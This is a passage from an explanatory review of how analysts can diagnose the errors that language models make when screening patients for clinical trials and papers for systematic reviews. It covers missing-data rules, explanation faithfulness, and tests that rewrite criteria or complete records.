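| The human reviewers made a mistake | 5 | Wrong reference label |
| The model combined the criteria by the wrong rule | 4 | Specification gap in the prompt |

These are the sums of the table's entries. The paper's text gives 32 wrong inferences and 18 unclear terms.

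The researchers clearly classified some cases correctly. One model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks on the grounds that the company wasn't part of the software industry. The reviewer counted any company that develops software, and only the reviewer could settle what the term covered. In another review, the models accepted papers about testing AI systems when the reviewer wanted papers about using AI to test software. The criteria explained that difference, so their wording didn't cause the error.

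Other errors are harder to classify. One model treated "Use Case Points" as a way of estimating software projects by expert judgement, but the human reviewers rejected the paper because the method relies on a formula. The researchers also attributed this error to unclear terms. A software specialist who had never seen the review could have pointed out the formula, so the error looks at least partly like a knowledge gap. One researcher derived the categories, three others reviewed them, and a fifth revised them. The team settled differences by discussion and calculated no measure of agreement, so nobody knows how often independent raters would separate unclear terms from wrong inferences in the same way.

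The way researchers collect errors can also change the mix of errors. In the review of industry studies, Gemini classified almost any study that mentioned industrial relevance as having taken place in the software industry. The other reviews accepted a paper if one model approved it. That rule would have passed 228 papers here, compared with the 33 that the human reviewer chose. The researchers instead added a third model and required all three to agree, which left 16 disagreements. Under the other reviews' rule, Gemini's loose reading of one phrase would have produced at least 195 disagreements, more than the whole table contains.

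The four errors in combining criteria came from the researchers' set-up. One review accepted papers that met either of two conditions, but the models sometimes required both. The researchers then had the model judge each condition separately and combined the answers with a program.

### Tracing an error to a rule

An analyst doesn't have to rely on free-form explanations if explicit rules produce the answer. *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SatIR, that searches for suitable trials this way. A language model, mainly GPT-4.1, rewrites the criteria as formal conditions and the patient's record as facts in the same form. The system links the medical terms to SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts that also records how they are related, for example that acute appendicitis is a kind of appendicitis. A database then finds the trials whose conditions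 fit the patient's facts.

Each condition consists of a variable, a comparison and a value. In "a current HbA1c below 7.0", the variable is the current HbA1c, the comparison is "less than" and the value is 7.0. If the system wrongly rejects a patient, an analyst can find the condition that failed and check each part of it.

Zhou and colleagues examined 74 cases in which SatIR missed a trial that TrialGPT had found and that GPT-5, acting as judge, considered suitable. The test used 59 invented patients and 3,621 real trials. The researchers set aside 17 cases that were unresolved or in which the judge was mistaken. Of the other 57, they attributed 14 to errors in translating the patient's record and 13 to errors in translating the trial. In 8 cases the record was less specific than the trial's condition, and in 6 it lacked a fact. The remaining 16 had other causes, including software bugs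 and deliberate design limits.

| Error | Example from the 74 cases | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misparsed condition | The system recorded a trial's target as cervical cancer screening instead of cervical cancer | Neither, since the text was clear |
| Wrong number | The system limited a group of adults to patients under 19 | Neither |
| Missing link in the vocabulary | The system didn't recognise an acute heart attack as a form of acute coronary syndrome | Knowledge gap |
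| Missing inference | The system didn't work out that a patient had intermittent claudication, leg pain caused by poor circulation | Knowledge gap or application error |
| Ambiguous wording | A criterion with "and/or" had more than one reading | Specification gap |

A trace shows which step failed but not always why. In the claudication case, the analyst can see that the fact is missing from the translated record. The language model may have lacked knowledge of which symptoms point to the condition, or it may have had that knowledge and failed to apply it.

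One case classified as a wrong number may be a specification gap. According to the researchers' note, a trial required an age "over 15 years". SatIR encoded this as more than 15 and rejected a patient who was exactly 15. Stanford's *Failure Case Analysis*, the project's own account of its errors, treats this as a parsing mistake and recommends correcting every trial with the same pattern. But if the trial's text said "over 15", only the trial team knows whether a 15-year-old qualifies. Applying one interpretation everywhere would fix the error in this trial but could cause errors in others.

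The "and/or" criterion is the only listed case that the researchers attribute to ambiguous wording, and it appears to be among the 17 they set aside. Vague criteria could still be common, because the system's design keeps many of them out of the count. SatIR drops conditions it can't express in its medical vocabulary, such as "adequate social support for follow-up", before it searches the database. A language model later compares the original texts directly, without a rule to trace. The 74 cases also come only from trials that SatIR missed and TrialGPT found, so they aren't a random sample of SatIR's errors.

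The translation can also fill a gap in the criterion without anyone noticing. A language model that turns the creatinine criterion into a rule might add the word "current". Patient A would then fail the condition, and the trace would show that the rule worked as written. The analyst would find the specification gap only by comparing the rule with the original criterion. Still, the added word is visible in the rule, whereas a free-form explanation might not mention the choice at all.

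One mistake can cause errors in many decisions. The missing claudication accounts for 7 of the 74 cases because it affected three trials and the researchers searched for trials under three different objectives. Correcting such a mistake can fix several decisions, but an analyst estimating how common each cause is should count it once.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the answer. Sorting errors by unfaithful explanations groups them by the model's justifications rather than by what caused them.

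In screening studies, a model can explain its reasoning correctly and still give the wrong answer. This happened frequently with one model in one of the reviews that Mäntylä and colleagues examined. The cause seemed to be the negation in the exclusion criterion "The task studied is not a software development task". Gemini showed the problem inconsistently, and GPT-4.1 mini didn't show it. Nievas and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in GPT-4. A rater who saw only the explanation in such a case would miss the error.

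A model can also give the right answer with a wrong explanation. Ghosh and colleagues point out that analysts find these cases only if they also read the explanations for correct decisions, as the clinicians who audited GPT-4's explanations did. For example, a model may reject Patient A because it has confused creatinine with another blood value. If the answer in the key is also "not met", an analyst who reads only the explanations for incorrect decisions will miss the mistake.

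Looking for visible mismatches catches only some unfaithful explanations, because a model can also give a false reason that fits its answer. None of these studies tested for that, and their models date from 2025 or earlier, so they provide no rate for the models of late 2026. An analyst can test for it directly by changing the fact that the explanation cites. For example, if the explanation for rejecting Patient A cites a normal latest creatinine reading, the analyst can raise that reading to 1.9 and run the case again. If the answer stays "not met", the latest reading probably wasn't the reason.

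Nievas and colleagues report a measure called "evidence faithfulness", which compares the sentences a model cites from the patient's note with those that human annotators marked as relevant. More accurate models tended to cite better evidence. However, the measure does not show whether a model based its answer on the sentences it cited.

The order of explanation and decision may matter. The model in the study by den Hamer and colleagues wrote out its reasoning before converting it into "met", "not met" or "unknown", so the reasoning could have influenced the answer. An explanation written after the decision can't have influenced it. In SatIR, the rules determine which trials the database returns, so the trace is reliable for that step, but not for the language model's work before and after it.

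### Raters who know the key, and errors with two causes

Raters usually know the answer in the key, which can influence the category they choose. If a model rejects Patient A because the latest reading is normal, a rater may call this faulty reasoning when the key lists "met" and accept it when the key lists "not met". Either way, the rater misses the gap in the criterion. Raters can reduce this bias by sorting a mixture of right and wrong decisions with the key hidden. They then have to judge whether the criterion supports each explanation, instead of looking for a reason why it must be wrong.

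Most schemes also put each error in a single category, although some errors have two causes. One trial in the SatIR analysis addressed a kind of muscle stiffness that occurs in severe dementia. The system hadn't recorded the stiffness as the trial's target or as one of the patient's conditions, and correcting only one of these omissions wouldn't have produced a match on that condition. The researchers classified the case as missing clinical inference.

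The two main causes can combine in the same way. Suppose a woman's creatinine was 1.2 two years ago and 0.9 last month, and the trial team wants to count any high reading. A model that has only the men's limit classifies both readings as normal and answers "not met". If someone supplies the women's limit, the model can classify the older reading as high, but it may still answer "not met" because it counts only the latest one. If someone specifies that any reading counts but doesn't supply the women's limit, the answer is still wrong.

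When an error involves both a knowledge gap and a specification gap, a rater who has to choose one category will leave the other unrecorded. It is better to record both and note whether correcting each one alone would change the answer. The explanation rarely shows whether it would, so the analyst has to change the input and run the model again.

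## Errors when the patient record lacks a needed fact

The patient record, one of the inputs an analyst can change, often lacks a fact that a criterion needs. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, cites earlier studies in which incomplete or unclear data left 20% to 25% of patients without a definite classification. When a model guesses in such a case, a wrong guess can look like an error caused by missing medical knowledge or a vague criterion.

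Patient C has chronic kidney disease, but his record contains no creatinine reading. A model marks him as meeting the criterion "serum creatinine above the upper limit of normal" because kidney disease raises creatinine. The missing reading may explain the error, since the model might have applied the criterion correctly if the record had contained one. Analysts may instead blame a gap in the model's medical knowledge, because early kidney disease can leave creatinine in the normal range, though the model may not have that gap. They may also blame the criterion, which doesn't specify whether a diagnosis can replace a test result.

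### Two missing-data rules

If "not recorded" means absent, Patient C has no high reading, so the correct label is "not met". If it means unknown, the correct label is "cannot be determined". A model that answers "not met" is therefore correct only under the first rule.

The rule also affects who enters the trial. High creatinine is an inclusion criterion in n2c2, so treating it as absent keeps Patient C out. If another trial excluded people with high creatinine, the same rule would admit him even though no one had checked his kidney function.

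Neither rule suits every fact. A doctor writing a full referral letter would normally mention a past heart attack, so a letter that doesn't mention one is some evidence that it never happened. A missing creatinine result is not evidence that creatinine was normal, because the doctor may not have ordered the test. The type of document matters too. In the TrialGPT 2.0 study by Fang and colleagues, one hospital's cancer consultation notes averaged 987 words, while notes from patients' calls to a recruitment office averaged 22 and could easily omit a heart attack.

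Den Hamer and colleagues used both rules. They assumed that their patient summaries were complete for the disease under study, except for protein expression and gene mutations, and treated missing facts on unrelated matters as unknown. They describe these rules as part of their scoring method. If the prompt did not include them, that omission may have caused some of the 442 errors they classed as incorrect reasoning.

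### The rules in published systems

Other systems put a missing-data rule in the prompt, but the rules differ. Two examples are the system in *Controlled LLM-based Reasoning for Clinical Trial Retrieval* (2024), which searches for suitable trials, and the one in *The Daily Dose* (2026), which prepares summaries for radiotherapy doctors. In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote out the convention behind the original TrialGPT labels to test other models on those labels.

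| Source of the rule | What to do when a fact is missing | Consequence for Patient C |
|---|---|---|
| Wornow and colleagues | Answer "false" if the criterion is impossible to assess, but infer "true" where common sense supports it | "Not met", unless the model infers high creatinine from his diagnosis |
| Nievas and colleagues | Use the label "no relevant information" where it fits, and handle gaps "carefully" | Depends on whether the diagnosis counts as relevant |
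| *Controlled LLM-based Reasoning for Clinical Trial Retrieval* | Use "no relevant information", but assume a condition if its likelihood is high | Depends on how likely the model thinks high creatinine is |
| TrialGPT convention, as worded by He and colleagues | Allow clinically supported inferences, and sometimes treat an unmentioned condition as absent | Probably "not enough information", since a required value is missing |
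| *The Daily Dose* | List the criterion under "Unknown" | "Unknown" |
| TrialGPT 2.0 | Lower the confidence score if staff could obtain the fact during screening | The trial can stay on his list, with lower confidence |

Some of these rules are themselves vague. "Carefully" doesn't specify which label to choose, and "high" likelihood has no threshold. If a model and an annotator disagree about Patient C under such a rule, the cause may be a specification gap in the rule.

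He and colleagues measured how often models recognise missing information when the prompt includes each dataset's rule. They compared Qwen Flash, an inexpensive language model, with JEV, a system that chooses between fixed answers without writing text. In one dataset, the hospital notes lacked the information needed to answer 142 questions. Qwen Flash recognised this for 9.9% of them and JEV for 56.3%. Qwen Flash answered "not met" to about three quarters of them. One question was whether a patient had had visual symptoms before admission. The note described a neurological examination in hospital but not the patient's earlier symptoms, and Qwen Flash answered "not met".

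The prompt defined a label for missing information, so the lack of such a label can't explain these errors. Qwen Flash ran with its reasoning mode off, but turning it on in a separate comparison brought no clear improvement. On the TrialGPT data, JEV made the opposite error more often than Qwen Flash. When the models judged several criteria at once, JEV reported insufficient information for 80 of 495 criteria that the key marked as met or not met, compared with 25 for Qwen Flash. A test of missing data therefore needs to include complete records too, because otherwise a model could score well by always answering "unknown".

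### The reimbursement benchmark

In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) tested stronger models on a similar task. They used South Korea's rules on when national health insurance pays for drugs against cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. As in trial screening, a patient must meet a list of written conditions. The benchmark has three labels, shown here with the drug topotecan for cervical cancer.

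| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | The patient meets every condition | Recurrent cancer, second line of treatment |
| Ineligible | The patient fails at least one condition, even if other facts are missing | Recurrent cancer, first line of treatment |
| Undeterminable | The patient fails no condition, but a missing fact leaves at least one open | Recurrent cancer, no line of treatment given |

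The researchers wrote one case of each kind for each of 74 drug regimens, 222 in total. Each case was a list of attributes, not a medical note. To make the cases difficult, they wrote ineligible cases that failed only one or two conditions and undeterminable cases that left only one or two unresolved.

Three specialists in gynaecological cancer and a nurse who reviews insurance claims checked the cases. The specialists noticed that deleting a fact doesn't always leave it unknown. For example, palliative regimens are for recurrent or metastatic disease, so the regimen reveals the stage even if the case omits it. The researchers removed further facts from such cases to make them undeterminable.

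Six models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini) received the official guideline as a PDF and judged each case three times. The majority answer counted as the model's judgement. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models correctly classified 93.2% to 98.6% of eligible cases and 86.5% to 97.3% of ineligible cases, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of undeterminable cases.

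Together, the six models made 235 errors:

| Error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap-filling: a definite answer to an undeterminable case | 196 | 83.4% |
| Criterion misapplication: confusing eligible with ineligible | 20 | 8.5% |
| False uncertainty: "undeterminable" when the facts settled the case | 19 | 8.1% |

In 188 of the 196 gap-filling errors, the model answered "eligible". The 83.4% figure partly reflects the benchmark's design, since a third of the cases were undeterminable. The models gave a definite answer to 44% of those.

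The prompt defined a case as undeterminable if the patient failed no condition but one or more conditions were "unevaluable due to absent clinical information". The 196 errors are therefore failures to follow a stated rule, not the result of a gap in the specification.

Gap-filling errors may not all be guesses about the patient, however. Seo and colleagues assigned the categories by comparing the correct label with the model's label, then read the models' short explanations for recurring patterns. In the largest group of gap-filling errors, the models had ignored a subheading that gave the purpose of the treatment. Most models also missed a footnote that restricted certain immunotherapies to designated hospitals. A model that overlooks this footnote is misreading the rules rather than guessing whether the hospital qualifies.

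The guideline's layout may also help explain why the models recognised only 16.7% of undeterminable cases for uterine cancer, compared with 63.5% for ovarian cancer. Seo and colleagues link the low figure to the complexity of the uterine rules, which include regimens with up to 11 conditions. But both cancers averaged 4.5 conditions per regimen, so that average can't explain the difference. A prompt that explained the guideline's structure and told the models to check each condition in turn did not significantly improve the results.

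Some of the models' answers might have been reasonable in a clinic. Seo and colleagues point out that when a record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may infer that the patient has had none, whereas an insurance reviewer must treat the evidence as missing. The error rate may therefore differ in trials that allow such inferences.

### Asking the investigator

A model can detect that a fact is missing but can't supply it. Kern's system, TrialTriage, requests missing facts by emailing the investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at that site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first extracts seven facts from a case description, including the diagnosis, age, creatinine and ECOG status, a score for how well a patient copes with daily life. Fixed rules then classify the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. If the case is ambiguous, the system sends the request, extracts the missing facts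 from the reply and applies the rules again. If two requests get no answer within 48 hours, it refers the case for manual review.

Kern tested TrialTriage on 90 invented patients with pancreatic cancer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4 each wrote 30 cases, divided equally between the three classes. TrialTriage's results matched the answer key on all 90, but only after a correction. In the first test on Grok's cases, its results had differed from the key on more than half, because the rules accepted "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern treated the terms as synonyms, changed the rules and ran the final evaluation on the same cases.

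That change is itself a rule for missing data. Most pancreatic cancers are adenocarcinomas, but some are neuroendocrine tumours, which need different treatment. If a note contains only "pancreatic cancer", the type is missing, and the new rule fills in the most common one.

Kern tried the email step on six of the ambiguous cases, playing the investigator himself. He supplied the missing facts for four, which the system then classified as eligible. For the other two, he replied that he didn't have the information, and they stayed ambiguous.

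Five experienced reviewers also classified the 30 cases written by Claude. They made five errors in 150 decisions:

| Reviewer's error | Number | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an 83-year-old, although the age limit was 80 | 2 | The fact was there |
| Accepted a patient whose liver enzyme level was 57, although the limit was 40 | 1 | The fact was there |
| Accepted a patient whose ECOG status appeared only as a description, without a number | 1 | Missing data |
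| Rejected a patient who had no bilirubin result | 1 | Missing data |

People sometimes break a stated missing-data rule too. The reviewers' written instructions were to classify any case with missing, vague or non-numeric data as ambiguous, but they failed to do so twice. Two errors are too few to show how often this happens.

Synthetic cases can show that the emails, the extraction and the rules work together, but not how well the system would handle real records. Each case was two or three sentences long and came from a prompt containing the same seven criteria as the rules, so a fact was either in those sentences or missing. In a hospital, the bilirubin result may be in another document or conflict with a later result, and a system that overlooks it would send the investigator an unnecessary question. The test also can't show how quickly real investigators would reply or how many emails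 a trial with 60 criteria would generate.

### When a model may infer a missing fact

Sometimes the record lacks a fact but contains enough to work it out. Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification*, built a system for such cases. It is neurosymbolic, which means that it combines a language model with formal logic. The language model first infers facts that the text supports but doesn't state. It then translates these, the recorded facts and the criteria into formulas, which a solver checks for contradictions. Let F stand for the recorded facts, I for the inferred facts and L for the trial's criteria. Then

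eligible = F, I and L contain no contradiction

In the paper's example, a trial requires an ECOG status of at least 3, which describes people who spend more than half of their waking hours in bed or in a chair. The patient walks independently and does his own shopping, but his note gives no ECOG score. The model infers a score of 0 or 1, which contradicts the criterion, so the solver rejects the patient.

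Without that inference, the solver would accept him, because a fact that appears in neither F nor I can take any value, including one that satisfies the criterion. This is a third missing-data rule, under which a patient passes unless something in the record rules him out. Patient C would pass screening for both a trial that required high creatinine and one that excluded it.

To test the inference step, Qu and colleagues took 100 cases that their system had judged correctly both with and without the step. A language model then removed or weakened evidence in two ways, leaving enough clues to support the original answer. The system judged 98.0% of the edited cases correctly with the inference step and 91.5% without it. It wrongly accepted 2 patients with the step and 15 without it.

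The gain was much smaller on ordinary cases. Across three openly available models and 600 patient-trial pairs, average accuracy was 72.8% with the inference step and 72.4% without it. On the 2021 cases, the step slightly reduced accuracy. Qu and colleagues also warn that the model can fill in too many missing facts. The edited cases couldn't fully reveal this risk, because each was meant to contain enough clues for the right answer.

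An inference is legitimate if the recorded facts leave only one medically plausible answer to the criterion and the trial accepts inferred evidence. The note about walking and shopping rules out an ECOG status of 3, but it wouldn't be enough to decide a criterion that required exactly 0. Patient C's diagnosis doesn't establish his creatinine level either, though a high level would be a safe inference if he were on dialysis for kidney failure.

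A trial's team decides whether to accept inferred evidence. In Kern's study, a case was ambiguous because the record described the patient's condition without giving an ECOG score, and the reviewer who accepted the patient made an error. Under Qu and colleagues' approach, inferring the score from such a description could be correct.

Requiring an explicit record of every fact can also cause a system to miss trials. Zhou and colleagues traced one of SatIR's missed trials to a required diagnosis of widespread metastatic cancer, which they thought unlikely to be coded in any patient's note.

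### Completing the record and stating the rule

An analyst can test whether missing data caused an error, such as the model answering "met" for Patient C when the answer key has "cannot be determined", by rerunning the case with two separate changes.

For the first change, the analyst completes the record with a recent creatinine reading, 1.0 mg/dL in one version and 1.9 in another. The correct answers are "not met" and "met", respectively. Both versions are necessary, because a model that always treats creatinine as high would get the second one right by luck. The values should be far from the limit, so that differences between laboratories don't change the correct answer.

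The second change keeps the original record unchanged and adds a missing-data rule to the prompt: "If the record contains no creatinine result, answer 'cannot be determined'."

| Answers with the reading added | Answer with the rule stated | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | The model can judge the criterion but needed the rule. If the original prompt had none, the cause was a specification gap |
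| Both right | Wrong | The model can judge the criterion but doesn't notice the missing fact or doesn't follow the rule |
| At least one wrong | Right | The rule corrects this answer, but the model would still misjudge some patients whose records are complete |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | Missing data isn't the only problem |

If the model still fails with the reading added, the analyst has to look for a knowledge gap, another specification gap, or an error in interpreting or applying the facts. If the model succeeds, it has enough knowledge to judge these two readings, but it might still lack knowledge of the limit for women.

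The eligible and ineligible cases in the reimbursement benchmark resemble completed records, and the models judged most of them correctly. This doesn't prove they noticed every condition, because the patient in the ineligible case may have failed a different condition from the one left open in the undeterminable case. To test the footnote about designated hospitals, an analyst would have to add to the record that the hospital is not designated. A model that still answered "eligible" would have overlooked or misapplied the footnote. The prompt already contained the missing-data rule, so the second change would be to repeat it beside the condition being tested.

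Fang and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse, using 100 pairings of patients and trials. They removed either a fact critical to the trial or an irrelevant one, and TrialGPT 2.0's confidence fell more when the critical fact was missing. Removing irrelevant facts served as a control, because any edit to a record might change a model's answer. An analyst who adds a creatinine reading to Patient C's record can likewise add an irrelevant result, such as an eye test, to another copy. Running each version several times helps show whether a changed answer is just random variation.

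## Rewriting the criteria and screening the same patients again

An analyst can test for a specification gap much as they would for a missing test result, by supplying the missing information and running the case again. In a specification ablation, the analyst replaces the vague criterion with a more detailed one and keeps the model, patients and reference labels the same. The analyst then compares the model's answers for each patient before and after the change.

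The trial team might decide that only the latest reading counts and change the criterion to "most recent serum creatinine above the upper limit of normal". Patient A, whose creatinine fell from 1.9 to 1.0, now clearly doesn't meet it. If the model marked him "met" under the old wording and "not met" under the new, the missing rule about which reading to use probably caused the error. Patient B serves as a check because she has only one reading. The new wording doesn't affect her case, so a model that doesn't know the upper limit for women should still misjudge her.

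The labels have to match the new wording. If the annotators marked Patient A "met" because they counted any high reading, a model that follows the new criterion will look wrong. Once the team has settled the meaning, someone has to relabel such patients and score both runs against the corrected labels.

| Old wording | New wording | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The new wording supplied something the model needed, either a trial decision or a medical fact |
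| Wrong | Wrong | The error has another cause, or a second one |
| Right | Wrong | The new wording misled the model, or the earlier answer was right by luck |
| Right | Right | The model didn't need the new wording for this patient |

A total score shows only the net effect of a rewrite. If a model screens 80 of 100 patients correctly with the old wording and 88 with the new, the new wording may have fixed eight errors and caused none, or fixed 15 and caused seven. Some answers also change by chance, so the analyst should run the old wording twice and count how many answers differ between the two runs.

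### The refined n2c2 definitions

In 2024, Wornow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models now, on the benchmark with the short n2c2 definitions and with refined versions. They refined the definitions by hand, using three training patients who met each criterion and three who didn't.

Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "met" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly "met" cases that the model finds. Then

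F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all 13 criteria before calculating the score. The n2c2 version averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

| | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, refined | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
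| Wrong "not met" answers (approximate) | 120 | 37 | 240 | 83 |
| Wrong "met" answers (approximate) | 42 | 44 | 70 | 120 |

The last two rows are estimates based on the published scores and the test set's 459 "met" and 659 "not met" labels. GPT-4's errors fell by half, from about 160 to 81, entirely because it wrongly marked fewer cases "not met". GPT-3.5 also gave fewer wrong "not met" answers, but it gave about 50 more wrong "met" answers, so the refined wording probably caused some new errors.

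The two models' scores with the refined wording come from different set-ups. GPT-4 read one note at a time and judged all the criteria together, while GPT-3.5 read all the notes and judged one criterion at a time. Wornow and colleagues don't specify the set-up for the original wording, so the micro-F1 gains of 0.08 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for GPT-3.5 may partly reflect a change of set-up. But with the refined wording, changing the set-up moved micro-F1 by at most 0.03 for GPT-4 and 0.05 for GPT-3.5, so it is unlikely to explain the full gains.

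### What the new definitions added

Only six of the 13 refined definitions changed in substance, and they changed in different ways. The higher scores would be good evidence of specification gaps if these changes had only settled questions that the original definitions left open.

| Criterion | Original definition | Main change | What the change supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The patient must speak English | "Assume that the patient speaks English, unless otherwise explicitly noted" | A missing-data rule |
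| Dietary supplements | Taken in the past two months, excluding vitamin D | Multivitamins and calcium carbonate always count, and the model should be "lenient and broad" | A decision about what counts, a medical fact, and a hint about how generously to judge |
| Advanced heart disease | At least two of four signs | A reminder that two signs are necessary, and an instruction to "be strict" | No new rule, only pressure to apply the existing one |

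The missing-data rules may matter most. Wornow and colleagues added a similar rule to the criterion that patients make their own medical decisions. Doctors often have no reason to record either fact, and the model was instructed to answer "false" if it couldn't assess a criterion. These two criteria account for 156 of the 459 "met" labels. With the refined definitions, GPT-4 missed only one of the 156. If it had missed about half of them with the original definitions, the two added rules would explain its entire improvement. This can't be confirmed because the published results give scores by criterion only for the refined definitions.

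The supplement definition combines a fact with a decision. A pharmacist could explain that people take calcium carbonate as a supplement. Since people also take it for heartburn, only the organisers could decide that it always counts as one. A model that improved on this criterion may have needed either the fact or the decision.

The words "lenient" and "strict" raise a different problem, because Wornow and colleagues chose them after seeing how the annotators had labelled the training patients. They kept the test patients separate, but the same annotation project produced both sets of labels. The refined wording may therefore have led the models to reproduce the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. The gain could be smaller in another hospital, where different people judge the patients.

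One change even made a criterion less specific. The original diabetes definition lists the complications that count as major. The refined version presents them as examples and also accepts combinations of conditions that imply severe diabetes. If this change made the model's answers match the labels more often, the annotators probably hadn't kept to their own list.

The creatinine definition was reworded from "Serum creatinine > upper limit of normal" to "Serum creatinine level above the upper normal limit", which means the same thing. Neither version specifies which of Patient A's readings counts, so the experiment didn't test whether a clearer rule would fix GPT-4's eight errors on this criterion. Creatinine and the six other definitions that kept their meaning could have served as controls. If scores on these seven also rose, something other than clearer criteria must have contributed.

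Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the gain. When Wornow and colleagues more than doubled the length of GPT-4's prompt in the main set-up by adding a worked example, micro-F1 fell by 0.03.

### Guidance from experts and guidance from the model

To check whether new wording gave the model information it lacked, an analyst can have the model write the wording itself. A model that hasn't seen the labels or the protocol can draw only on the criterion and its training. If its wording improves its answers, the model already had the useful information but hadn't used it. The wording may also contain a correct guess about what the trial team meant, which would improve the score without showing that the original criterion was clear.

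Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas compared the two kinds of guidance in two studies. In their head and neck cancer study, Beattie and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 either no guidance, guidance from a physician, or guidance written by the model. The physician explained how to reason about each criterion and listed useful keywords. The model's guidance was mostly lists of words suggesting that a criterion is or isn't met.

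Accuracy is a poor measure for this study. Judging by the published scores, about 700 of the 756 labels for the 54 test patients were "met", so a program that always answered "met" would have been right 93% of the time. None of the tested methods reached that figure. The Youden index avoids the problem:

Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of truly "not met" cases that the model marks "not met". The index is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for a program that always gives the same answer.

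| Model and type of prompt | No guidance | Model's own guidance | Physician's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, structured answer | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4, structured answer | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The physician's guidance helped in every case, but when GPT-3.5 gave structured answers, the guidance mostly made the model more likely to answer "met". Its accuracy rose from 64% to 91%, but it correctly identified only 21 of the 56 unmet criteria, down from 32. GPT-4's improvement with structured answers was more convincing, because its sensitivity rose from 76% to 88% while its specificity fell by only two percentage points.

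The models' own guidance helped only GPT-4, and only when it reasoned step by step. The gain was 0.06, about half the gain from the physician's guidance. This suggests that GPT-4 already had some of the useful information, but the evidence is weak because changing a few answers on the 56 unmet criteria could produce a gain of this size.

A third approach, Self-Discover, provides stronger evidence. The model selects from ready-made reasoning steps and combines them into a plan. GPT-4 reached 0.73 with this method and no guidance about the criteria. It may therefore have had enough knowledge to apply many of them once it had a good procedure, which would make its earlier mistakes application errors. But Self-Discover and the physician's guidance may have fixed different mistakes, even though their total scores were similar.

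Results on one criterion look more like a specification gap. The trial excluded anyone with "Prior invasive malignancy with an expected disease-free interval of less than 3 years". It is unclear whether the three years are counted back from enrolment or forward from it, and a literal reading might even include the cancer under study. With structured answers, GPT-4 correctly passed 17 of 49 patients without guidance, 4 with its own guidance and 28 with the physician's. The physician seems to have supplied something that GPT-4 couldn't produce on its own, though it could have been a medical fact, a trial decision or a better way to find the relevant dates.

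A model's guidance can also contain mistakes. The guidance on ECOG status, for example, describes a score of 5 as "bedridden". On that scale, 5 means the patient has died, and people confined to a bed or chair score 4. The trial accepted only scores of 0 to 2, so this mistake was probably harmless. But if the model didn't know the correct creatinine limit, it could write a wrong one into the guidance as an instruction for screening patients.

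### Expert guidance on n2c2

In *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching*, Beattie, Neufeld and colleagues (2024) used the n2c2 patients to compare expert guidance with guidance written by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also received GPT-4's guidance, so only GPT-4 used its own advice.

| Model and type of prompt | Accuracy with GPT-4's guidance | Accuracy with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
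| GPT-3.5, structured answer | 66% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 64% | 77% |
| GPT-4, structured answer | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 85% | 86% |

The GPT-4 results cover 40 patients, or 520 decisions. With structured answers, expert guidance led to 51 more correct decisions than GPT-4's own guidance. With step-by-step reasoning, the difference was only two decisions. Reasoning step by step may have mattered more for GPT-4's accuracy than the experts' information. The study had no test without guidance, so it doesn't show whether either kind of guidance helped.

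Some errors persisted despite expert guidance. In the best set-up, GPT-4 correctly judged whether patients had a heart attack in the past six months for only 65% of them, mainly because it counted older heart attacks. Rewriting "past six months" is unlikely to help if the model can't compare dates. But in the study by Wornow and colleagues, where the prompt stated the current date, GPT-4 made only two errors on this criterion among 86 patients. That study also gave GPT-4 whole notes rather than selected passages, so the date may not fully explain the difference.

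In both UT Southwestern studies, the researchers refined the expert guidance by comparing the models' answers with the labels of 20 patients, and in the n2c2 study they continued until the scores reached a target. They did not refine the model's guidance this way, which gave the experts an advantage. A fairer comparison would let both the experts and the model learn from the same labelled patients, or neither.

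The guidance may also have changed which parts of the record the models received. In both studies, a search program used the prompt to select five passages from the patient's documents. With "biopsy" and "histopathology report" in the prompt, the program could find a pathology result that it missed when given only the criterion. The guidance would then have fixed an error caused by missing evidence, even if the criterion was clear and the model had the medical knowledge it needed.

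An analyst who sees a gain after rewriting a criterion can check for these other explanations.

| Possible explanation for the gain | Check |
|---|---|
| The new wording contains medical facts | Ask a specialist who hasn't seen the trial which additions they could have supplied, and test those separately |
| It reflects the annotators' habits | Have the trial team write it without seeing the labels, and have new annotators label the test patients |
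| It helps the search program find evidence | Give the model the same passages in both runs |
| It makes the model readier to give one answer | Count wrong "met" and wrong "not met" answers separately |
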